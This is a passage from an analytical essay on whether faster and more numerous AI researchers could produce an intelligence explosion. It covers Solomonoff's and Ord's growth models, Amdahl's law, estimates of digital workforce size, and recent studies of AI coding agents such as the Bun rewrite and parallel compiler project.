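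Ord attributes the series to Solomonoff in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The calculation that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, actually made is about numbers of machines more than their speed. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, that this rate is proportional to the size of the computer science community (human and artificial), and that somebody spends a fixed sum each year on more machines. If *c* is the size of the community, *x* the computing power a dollar buys and *R* the rate of spending, then

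d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*,

where the constant *A* is set so that a community of the original size halves the cost in four years. (This *A* has nothing to do with algorithmic efficiency.) With *c* and *x* both starting at 1, the two equations combine into

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Because of the squared term, *c* reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive *R*. When *R* is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff calculates that *c* reaches infinity in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, and he expected the community to grow by a factor of at least 100 in about 11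 years.

The simpler series makes five assumptions:

- Machines can do all the work of designing and making faster chips, and do it as well as people.
- Doubling the speed of the chips doubles the speed of the researchers' thought.
- Each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the one before.
- No step has to wait for anything slower than thought, such as a factory.
- Chips can go on getting faster for ever.

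The last of these is certainly false, because by the twentieth doubling the machines would have about two minutes to design, manufacture and move onto a new generation of chips.

Hanson made two objections in 1996. The first was that computer power is not the same as smartness. Another subscriber replied the same day that it doesn't have to be, since the argument starts from human-level intelligence and needs only speed after that. Hanson's second objection, which is harder to answer, was that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, developed this objection by looking at the number of researchers. He did not think that doubling times had shortened in proportion to the number of people working on hardware, though he had no figures and asked his readers for some. He also did not expect that doubling the number of people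 next year would double the pace.

Doubling the number of researchers differs from doubling their thinking speed because a larger group duplicates work and spends more time on coordination, which a faster group of the same size need not do. But Hanson's evidence could also mean that each doubling is harder than the last, which would slow fast researchers too. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much thought as the one before, the calendar times are 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to eight years instead of four. If each takes twice as much thought, every doubling takes two years. If each takes more than twice as much, the doublings take longer and longer. Whether gains in software efficiency can sustain themselves similarly depends on whether researchers speed up faster than the problems get harder.

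Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, answered Hanson within hours and conceded most of this. He had meant the series as an illustration of positive feedback, and as a scenario it "does not describe a plausible situation". He saw no justification for continuing the doublings for ever, or for assuming that AIs would have exactly our abilities and our doubling time. He still thought it useful as a minimum case, because it leaves out any improvement in the quality of thought. (In the same message he said that, with a Manhattan Project behind him and a brain's worth of computing power, he could probably build a transhuman intelligence within five years, so his caution had limits.)

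### What it takes to reach infinity

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, gives an exact condition for when a feedback process of this kind reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord points out that self-improvement happens in rounds, because each system has to be designed and built before it can help with the next one. Many mathematical models treat the process as continuous instead. He calls the length of a round the generation time, a term borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics.

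Let *T*<sub>n</sub> be the generation time of round *n*, and let Δ*A*<sub>n</sub> be the amount that the round adds to capability, however one measures it. Ord's Singularity Theorem states that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

Σ*T*<sub>n</sub> is finite and Σ Δ*A*<sub>n</sub> is infinite.

Each round adds a finite amount, so capability is finite after any finite number of rounds and can pass every level only through infinitely many. If the generation times have a finite sum, all of those rounds finish by some date; otherwise, only finitely many finish by any given date. The gains must also have no finite total, because otherwise even infinitely many rounds would only bring capability up to a ceiling.

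The four-year series passes both tests, since its generation times add up to four years and each round doubles the speed. But generation times can shrink towards zero without having a finite total. If the rounds take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total grows without limit, though it takes 12,367 rounds to reach ten years. Ord credits the roboticist Hans Moravec with finding the approximate threshold for computers that design faster computers. Machines that are *n* times as fast as the originals in round *n* are not fast enough, but *n*² times is plenty. If the first round took two years, speed would reach infinity in about 3.3 years with this quadratic growth.

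The condition on the gains is much easier to meet. They can even shrink from one round to the next, as long as their sum is infinite. But exceeding one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, each round multiplies capability *A* by 2<sup>A</sup>, but capability never reaches infinity because generation times fall only as 1/*n*. In the second, capability does reach infinity, even though round *n* adds only 1/*n*, because generation times fall slightly faster, as 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup>.

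Reaching infinity doesn't make the process in the second example the more alarming one. If its first round takes a year, it reaches infinity after about a century, but a year before then its total gain is only about 460 times what the first round added. The other process would have passed that level within its first few rounds. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes a real quantity will go to infinity. His theorem is more useful for showing that what matters in the argument from speed is how short the research cycle can become.

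Capability can double faster and faster even when research rounds don't get shorter, so its doubling time can mislead here. Suppose every round takes six months, but the rounds multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 16, then 256. The doubling time falls from six months to three, then to six weeks, then to about three weeks, and continues toward zero. This growth is super-exponential because the percentage rate keeps rising, but with only two rounds a year, capability is finite at every date.

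### A floor under the cycle

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developers can improve AI through many loops of very different lengths. It might take decades to design a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, months to design a better method of pretraining (the long first stage of training a model), and seconds to redesign a scaffold, the ordinary program that gives a model its tools and instructions. The fast loops change only a small part of the system. A model that keeps redesigning its own scaffold will probably find some improvements and then run out of them, since the model itself stays the same.

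If no doubling in the four-year series can take less than six months, the first three still take 2 years, 1 year and 6 months, and every later one takes 6 months.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Time with no floor | Time with a six-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 years | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
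| 4 | 16 times | 3.75 years | 4 years |
| 5 | 32 times | 3.875 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 3.996 years | 7 years |
| 20 | about a million times | 2 minutes short of 4 years | 12 years |

With the floor, growth becomes a steady exponential from the third doubling on. Speed quadruples every year but never becomes infinite. This is still much faster than the pace of human researchers, who doubled speed every two years and would have made chips 32 times as fast over ten years. Even with the floor, the machines make them about 65,000 times as fast in the same period, provided that the other four assumptions hold and physics allows it.

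Once research cycles reach their minimum length, growth is linear if each cycle adds a fixed amount of capability and exponential if each multiplies capability by a fixed factor. Ord finds exponential growth quite plausible. In that case, progress might at first grow at the pace set by human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, cycles would shorten and the growth rate would climb, making growth temporarily super-exponential. When cycles can't get any shorter, growth would settle into an exponential faster than the initial one, then flatten as capability approaches some ceiling. Ord adds that even a speed-up that doesn't change the shape of the curve could be dangerous.

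He also suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. This seems sensible, because a falling cycle time is easier to measure than intelligence, and outsiders can't tell from a few months of rising growth rates whether the cycle is close to its minimum length.

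### Time spent waiting

The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave his name to a rule that shows where a floor might come from. If researchers spend a share *w* of their time waiting for things that cannot go faster, and they do everything else *s* times as fast, then research as a whole speeds up by

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

If a project is 80% thinking and 20% waiting, researchers who think 100 times as fast cut the thinking to 0.8% of the original time. Adding the 20% spent waiting gives 20.8%, so the project runs 4.8 times as fast. Even if thinking took no time, the waiting would limit the project to running 5 times as fast. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, which makes the project run 3.6 times as fast.

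| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times as fast | Thinking 100 times as fast | Limit at any speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 5% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

In the four-year series, waiting alone is enough to set a minimum doubling time. If the first doubling takes 0.4 years of waiting and 1.6 years of thought, and only the thinking gets faster, the doublings take 2 years, then 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and they level off at 0.4 years, or just under five months. However fast the machines think, their progress levels off at five times the human pace.

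The waiting share may not be fixed, because a researcher who thinks 100 times as fast would probably work differently. Today's laboratories often run an experiment because it costs less than paying a researcher to think harder about whether it is necessary. When thinking becomes cheap relative to experiments, it makes sense to plan each one more carefully and learn more from its results. People also wait less than the formula suggests if they have other projects to turn to, so the amount of research finished in a year could rise by more than five times even if no single project speeds up that much. Amdahl's law is strictest for a chain of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. A self-improvement loop is such a chain, because the next system has to exist before it can do any research, and this weakens the argument from speed.

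In software, the waiting is largely for computers to run experiments and train models. Thinking faster does not shorten a given training run, but it may lead to a method that needs a shorter one. The limit in the table therefore applies to a given research method, which researchers can sometimes change.

### Whether speed can replace quality

In *The coming technological singularity*, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called a mind equivalent to ours but running faster weakly superhuman. He thought strong superhumanity would involve more than speed, though he found it hard to say precisely what. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Weak and strong superhumanity correspond closely to speed superintelligence and qualitative superintelligence.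 Vinge also separated speed from quality when he allowed that people might build a human equivalent on weaker hardware if they accepted that it would think slowly.

Toby Walsh makes what he calls the "fast thinking dog" argument against the intelligence explosion. Intelligence, he says, takes more than thinking about a problem faster or for longer than someone else, and a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely ever to play chess. This is a good reply to the claim that speed alone will make a mind qualitatively better.

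The comparison to a sped-up dog is a poor objection, because developers would be speeding up a human-level researcher. A dog has no chance of proving a theorem this year, and would still have none if its mind ran a thousand times as fast. Suppose a mathematician has a 1% chance of solving some hard problem in a year of work. If the years are independent of one another, a hundred of them give her a 63% chance, and a machine of the same quality that runs a hundred times as fast gets that chance in one calendar year. Assuming independence favors the machine, since a mind that has failed for thirty years may simply lack the right idea, but the machine's chance is still well above zero.

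So the dog argument applies only to tasks where a machine has not reached the human level. If a system programs well but cannot choose research questions, running it faster produces more code but not better questions.

Speed can also improve the quality of the result within a fixed time, and chess programs are the usual example. A graph on the blog of Princeton's centre for information technology policy (CITP) shows their ratings rising in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while both computing power and the performance of the algorithms grew exponentially. The blog post uses this as evidence against the intelligence explosion, since exponential inputs apparently produced only linear progress. But the Elo rating scale is logarithmic. A player 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiply the odds by about 1.8 again.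 Ord therefore notes that the progress can equally well be described as exponential, and he thinks it unclear which description is better. On either scale, programs with more computing power play better moves, although better algorithms account for part of the rise. A chess program plays better with more time because its method already works and a longer search improves it.

Hutter considers a related case in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, in which an agent speeds up but its environment does not. If both speed up, as when a whole simulated world runs on a faster computer, nobody inside notices any difference. If only the agent speeds up, the world around it seems to slow down, and it has more time to think between events. Whether it then acts more intelligently depends on the environment. The extra time helps a great deal in chess but not in noughts and crosses. Research lies between the two,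 and the benefit varies by field, as with Deutsch's mathematician and astronomer.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considered a different way of speeding things up. He asked how much the development of Intel's next generation of chips would slow down if its engineers could use only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had sealed computers from 2018, then still in the future, whose design they could not copy. He thought progress would neither fall to roughly its 1998 level in the first case nor become ten times faster in the second.

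This is weaker evidence than it looks against the four-year series, in which faster computers speed up research in direct proportion. Intel's engineers would still have been thinking at human speed. Faster tools do not shorten that part of the work, so Amdahl's law predicts that they would help only a little. When the computer does the engineering itself, faster hardware speeds up the thinking too. Most of the historical evidence about faster computers and the pace of research has the same limitation as the Intel case, because people were doing the thinking.

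### How fast present systems work

Language models, which developers now use for research and programming, produce text in tokens, which are pieces of about three-quarters of an English word. The model has to finish one token before it can start the next, because each depends on those before it. For every token, the chip must read the model's internal numbers from memory. If those numbers take up 100 gigabytes and the chip can read 5,000 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most 50 tokens a second in a single train of thought, even if its arithmetic is infinitely fast. Ten chips could share the reading and in theory raise the limit to 500, but they would have to exchange results many times for each token, which also takes time.

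A chip twice as powerful does not necessarily let the AI researchers running on it think twice as fast. In the original debate, Leitl (1996) complained in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read from memory, was hardly rising. It has risen a great deal since then, but it still limits how fast one copy of a model can think. A chip can use each pass through its memory to advance many separate conversations at once, so extra capacity often makes it easier to run more copies than to run one copy faster.

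A programming project from 2026 gives an idea of how much finished work these speeds can produce. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used an AI model to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days that May. The original had 535,496 lines of code, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year. He has a stake in the result, because he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. But there is some independent evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in the installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so a great many people were running the new version by July.

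Up to 64 copies of the model, or agents, worked at once in groups of four. In each group, one agent wrote code, two looked for reasons it was wrong, and one applied the corrections. At their fastest, the agents together wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. They produced 690 million tokens in 11 days. For 64 agents, that averages about 11 tokens, or eight words, per second each, which is more than ten times as fast as an ordinary typist. They also took in 5.9 billion tokens of new text, or nearly a hundred tokens per second each, and few people can read even a tenth as fast. These averages include idle time, so agents were faster while working.

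Much of the delay was unrelated to how fast the model could think. Sumner had left the rented computer's disk at its default speed, and a single slow search could freeze the machine for minutes. It also ran out of disk space and crashed several times. Some tests took more than a minute each, and one of them checked a hundred times in a row that the program noticed a changed file. Compiling, which turns source code into a working program, was so slow that he forbade the agents to do it while they were writing. He also spent about three hours beforehand planning the translation with the model, and for most of the 11 days he read the output and adjusted the instructions when the agents went wrong, all at human speed.

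According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two days, and fixing the compiler errors took about 12 hours. (It gives the number of errors as about 1,600, but Sumner gives it as 16,000.) The last six days or so were spent mostly on getting a very large test suite to pass on six combinations of operating system and processor. If the agents had written the code and fixed the compiler errors instantly, the project would have taken 8.5 days instead of 11, a speedup of only 1.3 times. Faster thinking would also have saved time working out why tests failed, but it would not have made the tests themselves run faster.

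Translation is also an unusually favourable task. The old program defined what the new one should do, and more than a million automatic checks could test whether it did, but 19 known faults still got through, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. Research results can seldom be checked so completely, so the project is weak evidence about how fast the same model could find a better way to train its successor.

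The calendar time on Bun fell from a year to 11 days, a factor of 33, but most of that saving seems to have come from running dozens of agents around the clock rather than from the speed of each one. Three engineers working 2,000 hours each would put in 6,000 hours. If all 64 agents had run day and night for 11 days, they would have put in nearly 17,000. On those figures, an agent took almost three hours to make as much progress as an engineer makes in one, despite reading and writing much faster. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because the agents were not all busy the whole time. Sumner's estimate for the engineers is also only a guess.

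## Running many copies

Running dozens of agents at once accounted for most of the time Sumner saved on Bun. He could do this because a trained model is a file that its developer can load onto as many chips as it can buy or rent. The developer pays for training once, and after that each extra copy costs only the compute it runs on.

### From chips to workers

The number of workers a developer can run is

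*N* = *C* × *A* / *k*,

where *C* is its inference compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency (set to 1 at the start) and *k* is the compute that one worker needs at the starting efficiency. The hard part is *k*, because someone has to decide how much machine output equals a day of human work.

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, made this calculation for OpenAI's model GPT-5. They wrote it for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Their reasoning goes as follows:

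1. OpenAI had inference chips equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100s, or 44% of its total compute. Chips in such use reach only about 5% to 30% of their full speed, which gives around 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations a day.
2. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so these chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, the traffic on ChatGPT and OpenAI's other services suggests about 20 trillion. The authors settle on a median of 19 trillion.
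3. People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by this number gives 80 million workers.
4. A GPT-5 token may be worth less than a token of human thought, however. On software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens. At that rate an eight-hour day takes 800,000 to 8 million, and the same division gives 2.4 to 24 million workers.

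Combining the two approaches, Epoch AI arrives at a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. An older method divides a developer's compute by that of a human brain, perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and gives only about 100,000. That is 70 times fewer. (The authors put the gap at 500 times, perhaps because they revised their own figure. A summary of the article still speaks of tens of millions of workers.)

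The estimate covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with it. It also assumes that the whole inference fleet is available, although OpenAI needs those chips to serve its customers. But AI research employs few people. The authors estimate that the leading developers have around 10,000 staff combined, and not all of them are researchers. One per cent of the fleet would be equivalent to 70,000 workers, but only 4,000 at the bottom of the interval. The estimate is therefore too uncertain to show that a small part of the fleet would outnumber the people doing AI research.

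Other guesses are of similar size. *Counting AGIs* collects several, including researcher Tom Davidson's figures of 3 million copies of GPT-5 running in parallel and 30 million of GPT-6. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AGI arrives. The 7 million figure is based only on OpenAI's chips, while most of the world's AI compute is probably outside the leading developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

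A laboratory that runs more digital researchers has fewer chips left for experiments. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that experiments already limit research output, so a laboratory should run no copies at all if their ideas are no better than the best human's. This would be a serious problem for an intelligence explosion without better minds. But the conclusion follows only if the laboratory's human researchers already have enough good ideas and enough time to make the best use of every chip. Otherwise, at least some copies are worth running.

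### How fast the machine workforce grows

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare the growth of AI research effort with that of human research effort. They express AI effort as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could make the same contribution. Its growth depends on the two quantities at the top of the formula:

- The compute available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year.
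- The cost of running a model of a given quality falls about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a model with a better score on the MMLU exam cost about $0.04.

Together these let the number of copies grow 25-fold a year, while the supply of human researchers grows by at most 4%. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, because a 25-fold rise is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of only 82, since the AI workforce doubles every 79 days at that rate and human research effort doubles about every 18 years.

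MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this an underestimate because it leaves out smarter copies, which a sceptic about better minds would leave out anyway.

But the tenfold figure may be too high because it comes from prices, which also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept smaller margins. According to the paper's notes, the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.35-fold a year. Removing that effect leaves an efficiency gain of 7.4-fold and a workforce that grows about 18-fold.

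They also argue that doubling effective training compute roughly halves the cost of running a model of given quality. But a note to their paper uses a study of language models to derive a weaker relation, in which halving the running cost takes four times the effective training compute. Under that relation, the current tenfold yearly growth in effective training compute would cut running costs only 3.2-fold, and the workforce would grow about eightfold, which is still far more than 4%. More recent price data suggest that costs are falling faster than this. A September 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* finds that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

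Rapid growth in AI research effort adds little to the total while AI's share is small. Suppose AI research effort is 1% of human effort and grows 25-fold a year. After one year it is about a quarter of human effort, and total effort has risen by 28%. In the second year the total rises almost sixfold. The paper's conservative scenario begins when AI and human effort are equal and assumes that training runs can't get bigger. AI effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

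### Why numbers might be enough

Human history offers some evidence that numbers matter even when individual ability stays the same. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on population size. Discovering an idea also takes the same effort however many people use it. Twice as many people therefore have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. If *p* is the population and *g* is inventiveness per person, technology improves at the rate *gp*.

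Kremer added the assumption, due to Thomas Malthus, that population rises to whatever level the available technology can feed. The growth rate of population is then

(1/*p*) d*p*/d*t* = *gp* / (1 − α),

where α, which is less than 1, measures how strongly output responds to extra labour on a fixed amount of land. So the growth rate is proportional to the size of the population, and growth is super-exponential.

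The historical record roughly fits this. In the estimates Kremer collected, the world's population was 4 million around 10,000 BC and grew by 0.0045% a year. By 1960 it was 3 billion and grew by 2.0% a year, so population had risen about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. He also found that among societies with no technological contact, those that started with more people had faster technological change. Growth rates have fallen since the 1960s, which he explains with a fuller model in which people have fewer children once they are rich enough.

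None of this requires people to have become cleverer. But population was not the only thing that changed, and other models of the same history give more weight to property rights. Deutsch makes a similar point about culture by comparing Athens with the rest of the ancient world. Kremer himself allows that institutions may account for most of the variation in research output over short periods. An intelligence explosion would be very short by his standards, so his evidence supports any forecast for a laboratory much less well than it supports the general claim that more minds have more ideas.

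In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky (2021) asks what would happen if we could copy adults. In his simplest example, 100 people make 100 units of goods a year, which is enough to make 10 copies of people, and they have enough ideas to raise productivity by 5%. The next year, 110 people make 1.05 units each, so output is 15.5% higher. If the number of ideas keeps pace with the number of people, output grows by 16.6% the year after and 17.8% the year after that. In a sequel, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, he repeats his conclusion that the economy, which now takes decades to double, could double every year or even every month until it reached some limit.

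The copies in this example are no better than the originals. They matter because they can work immediately and because the economy can turn its output directly into more workers. The assumption most open to doubt is that extra people keep having useful ideas at the same rate.

Patel, who interviewed Deutsch, argues in his 2025 essay *What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like* that people pay too much attention to how intelligent each AI will be and too little to what AIs can do as a group. A company with one outstanding engineer cannot hire a thousand more like her, but if she were an AI model, it could copy her along with all her unwritten knowledge of the company's systems. Patel also expects AI workers to merge what they learn, so that a lesson from one department becomes available to every copy. An AI chief executive could run copies of itself throughout the company instead of relying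 on summaries from subordinates, as a human one must.

Epoch AI sees the same potential in shared learning, which would let millions of AI workers accumulate knowledge much faster than people do. But this advantage is more speculative than copying. Merging the experience of many copies usually means collecting records of their work and training on them, which takes time and compute, and the lessons they share can be wrong.

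### Duplicated effort

Kremer's simplest model assumes that twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. Economists often assume instead that the pace of research is proportional to *S*<sup>λ</sup>, where *S* is the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling it multiplies the pace by 2<sup>0.5</sup>, an increase of only 41%. One reason for a λ below 1 is that researchers working at the same time sometimes make the same discovery, and the second adds nothing.

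| Staff multiplied by | Pace if λ = 1 | Pace if λ = 0.75 | Pace if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 10 times | 5.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 | 100 times | 32 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 | 1,000 times | 178 times | 32 times |

MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, and cite some evidence that it is above 0.5. At that value, making research go ten times faster takes 21.5 times as many researchers. Ideas also get harder to find as research advances. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century's worth of technological progress in that time. The increase in their conservative scenario is more than 10,000 times as large.

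These values of λ describe people, and λ could be higher or lower for machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an argument by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) that about half of what looks like duplication in the human data is a fall in researchers' average ability. The most able people tend to become researchers first, so a growing profession draws on weaker candidates. The thousandth copy of a model is as good as the first, which suggests a higher λ for machines. But ten copies of one model are more likely to have the same idea than ten people with different educations, which suggests a lower λ, at least when the copies work on the same problem.

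The value of λ may also fall as the staff grows. In another note, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a suggestion from the economist Phil Trammell that researchers would first do the work they can do in parallel, until nearly everything left is a series of experiments that each depend on the one before. The pace of research would then rise with the logarithm of *S*. If a small increase from today's staff has the same effect as it would with a λ of 0.75, multiplying the staff by ten million makes research only 13 times as fast, compared with nearly 180,000 times as fast if λ stays at 0.75.

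When staff doubles, the two versions give similar results, 1.5 and 1.7 times the pace, so small changes in staffing reveal little about which is right. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear on the logarithmic version, especially once ideas also get harder to find. Neither curve seems to me reliable enough to settle the question, since nobody has ever multiplied a research staff by ten million.

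### Copies that share their mistakes

Asking several advisers helps because different people make different mistakes. Suppose each copy of a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of 101 copies is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is right 60% of the time, just like a single copy.

Even modestly correlated errors greatly reduce the benefit of running more copies. When *n* copies estimate a number and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are equivalent to slightly less than five independent estimates, and a million copies are equivalent to no more than five.

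Copies of a language model do not behave identically, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used this randomness to test what repeated attempts can achieve. They gave a model real faults from software projects and counted a fault as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests. The model solved 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250.

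That is a large gain, but far smaller than it would be if all the faults were equally hard. With a 15.9% chance of success on every attempt, 25 independent attempts would solve nearly 99% of them. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) traces the slow improvement to problems on which a single attempt almost never succeeds. Running more copies hardly helps with these problems, though it helps a great deal with those the model sometimes solves.

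Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise success. Without an automatic test, Brown and colleagues chose answers by majority vote or with a second model. The benefit levelled off after a few hundred attempts, even though further attempts kept producing correct answers. A developer can easily check whether a change improves efficiency, but it is harder to check whether a research direction is worth a year's work.

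Hutter grants that a larger society can produce more inventions but doubts that larger groups make more intelligent decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a 1999 chess match that illustrates this doubt. Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on each move after four world-class players had made suggestions. But most of the voters were much weaker than he was, and whether many novices can match an expert is a different question from whether many copies of an expert can outperform one. Fifty thousand copies of Kasparov would probably have voted for much the same moves as one Kasparov. They would have done far better than one Kasparov at playing fifty thousand separate games, and the argument from numbers depends on research being more like the separate games.

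### Teams of agents

In *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes setting 16 copies of a model to write a compiler from scratch. After nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux, a large operating system.

As long as there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task, and the extra agents stopped helping because they all hit the same fault, fixed it, and overwrote one another's corrections. The agents were able to do the work, but Carlini had to find a way to divide it. He had an established compiler handle a random selection of the files, so different agents met different faults and could make progress again.

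Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents more systematically, testing 180 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation and giving both the same tools and similar compute budgets. On financial analysis, which is easy to divide, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Teams whose agents worked separately and never checked one another's results also let through many more errors than teams with a coordinator.

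These tasks are much smaller than a research programme, and because the budgets were fixed, every message between agents used tokens that a single agent could have used on the task. A developer with millions of workers would not face quite that trade-off. But some steps would still depend on the results of others, however large the budget, which is a reason to expect λ to fall as the easily divided work runs out.

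### More work and more finished output

Machine labour in ordinary software companies has already increased enormously, and two 2026 studies measure how much of the increase reaches the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

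With all the tools combined, developers made 180% more commits (recorded changes to a program), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The gap between coding activity and releases was even wider for agents that work alongside a developer, which raised lines of code by 741%, submissions for review by 65% and releases by 20%. On four large app marketplaces, the study found more new apps but no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months.

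They attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and launching products. Demirer told Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity* that people have to complete some of these tasks because AI isn't good at them. The authors estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the machines' output and the human effort that follows it, so neither can replace much of the other. In a standard model with that elasticity and equal starting weights for the two inputs, doubling the machines' output alone raises the final output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%.

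*GATE* (2025), a model of automation and economic growth, separates the number of digital workers available for automated tasks from the share of tasks they can do. Demirer and colleagues measured a large rise in the number of workers and a smaller rise in the share of tasks. Their results are therefore good evidence that copies of a partly capable worker soon run into human bottlenecks, but weaker evidence about machines that can do every task, as premise 1 requires, because those machines could also do the reviewing.

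He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a company that did hand over much of the reviewing. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests (sets of changes that developers submit for review) per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company didn't limit the use of AI tools, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

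The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. To isolate the effect of AI, the authors compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods give only about 14% and 18%, and neither is clearly distinguishable from zero, though the authors think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

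Reviewers could not keep up with the company's total pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, leaving each reviewer with about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

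The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which mildly supports the idea that machines can take over reviewing. But many defects never lead to a reversal, and He and colleagues did not measure the value of the additional code. They found that between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the main AI tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold.

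## Self-improvement in which only efficiency grows

The company that He and colleagues studied got its extra machine labour by increasing its spending twentyfold. In a software intelligence explosion, the extra labour has to come from efficiency instead. Machine researchers find ways to run more copies of themselves on the same chips, and the new copies find further efficiency gains. A simple growth equation shows when this process speeds up and when it slows to a stop.

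### One turn of the loop

Most models of the process start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

d*A*/d*t* = δ *L*<sup>λ</sup> *A*<sup>1−β</sup>.

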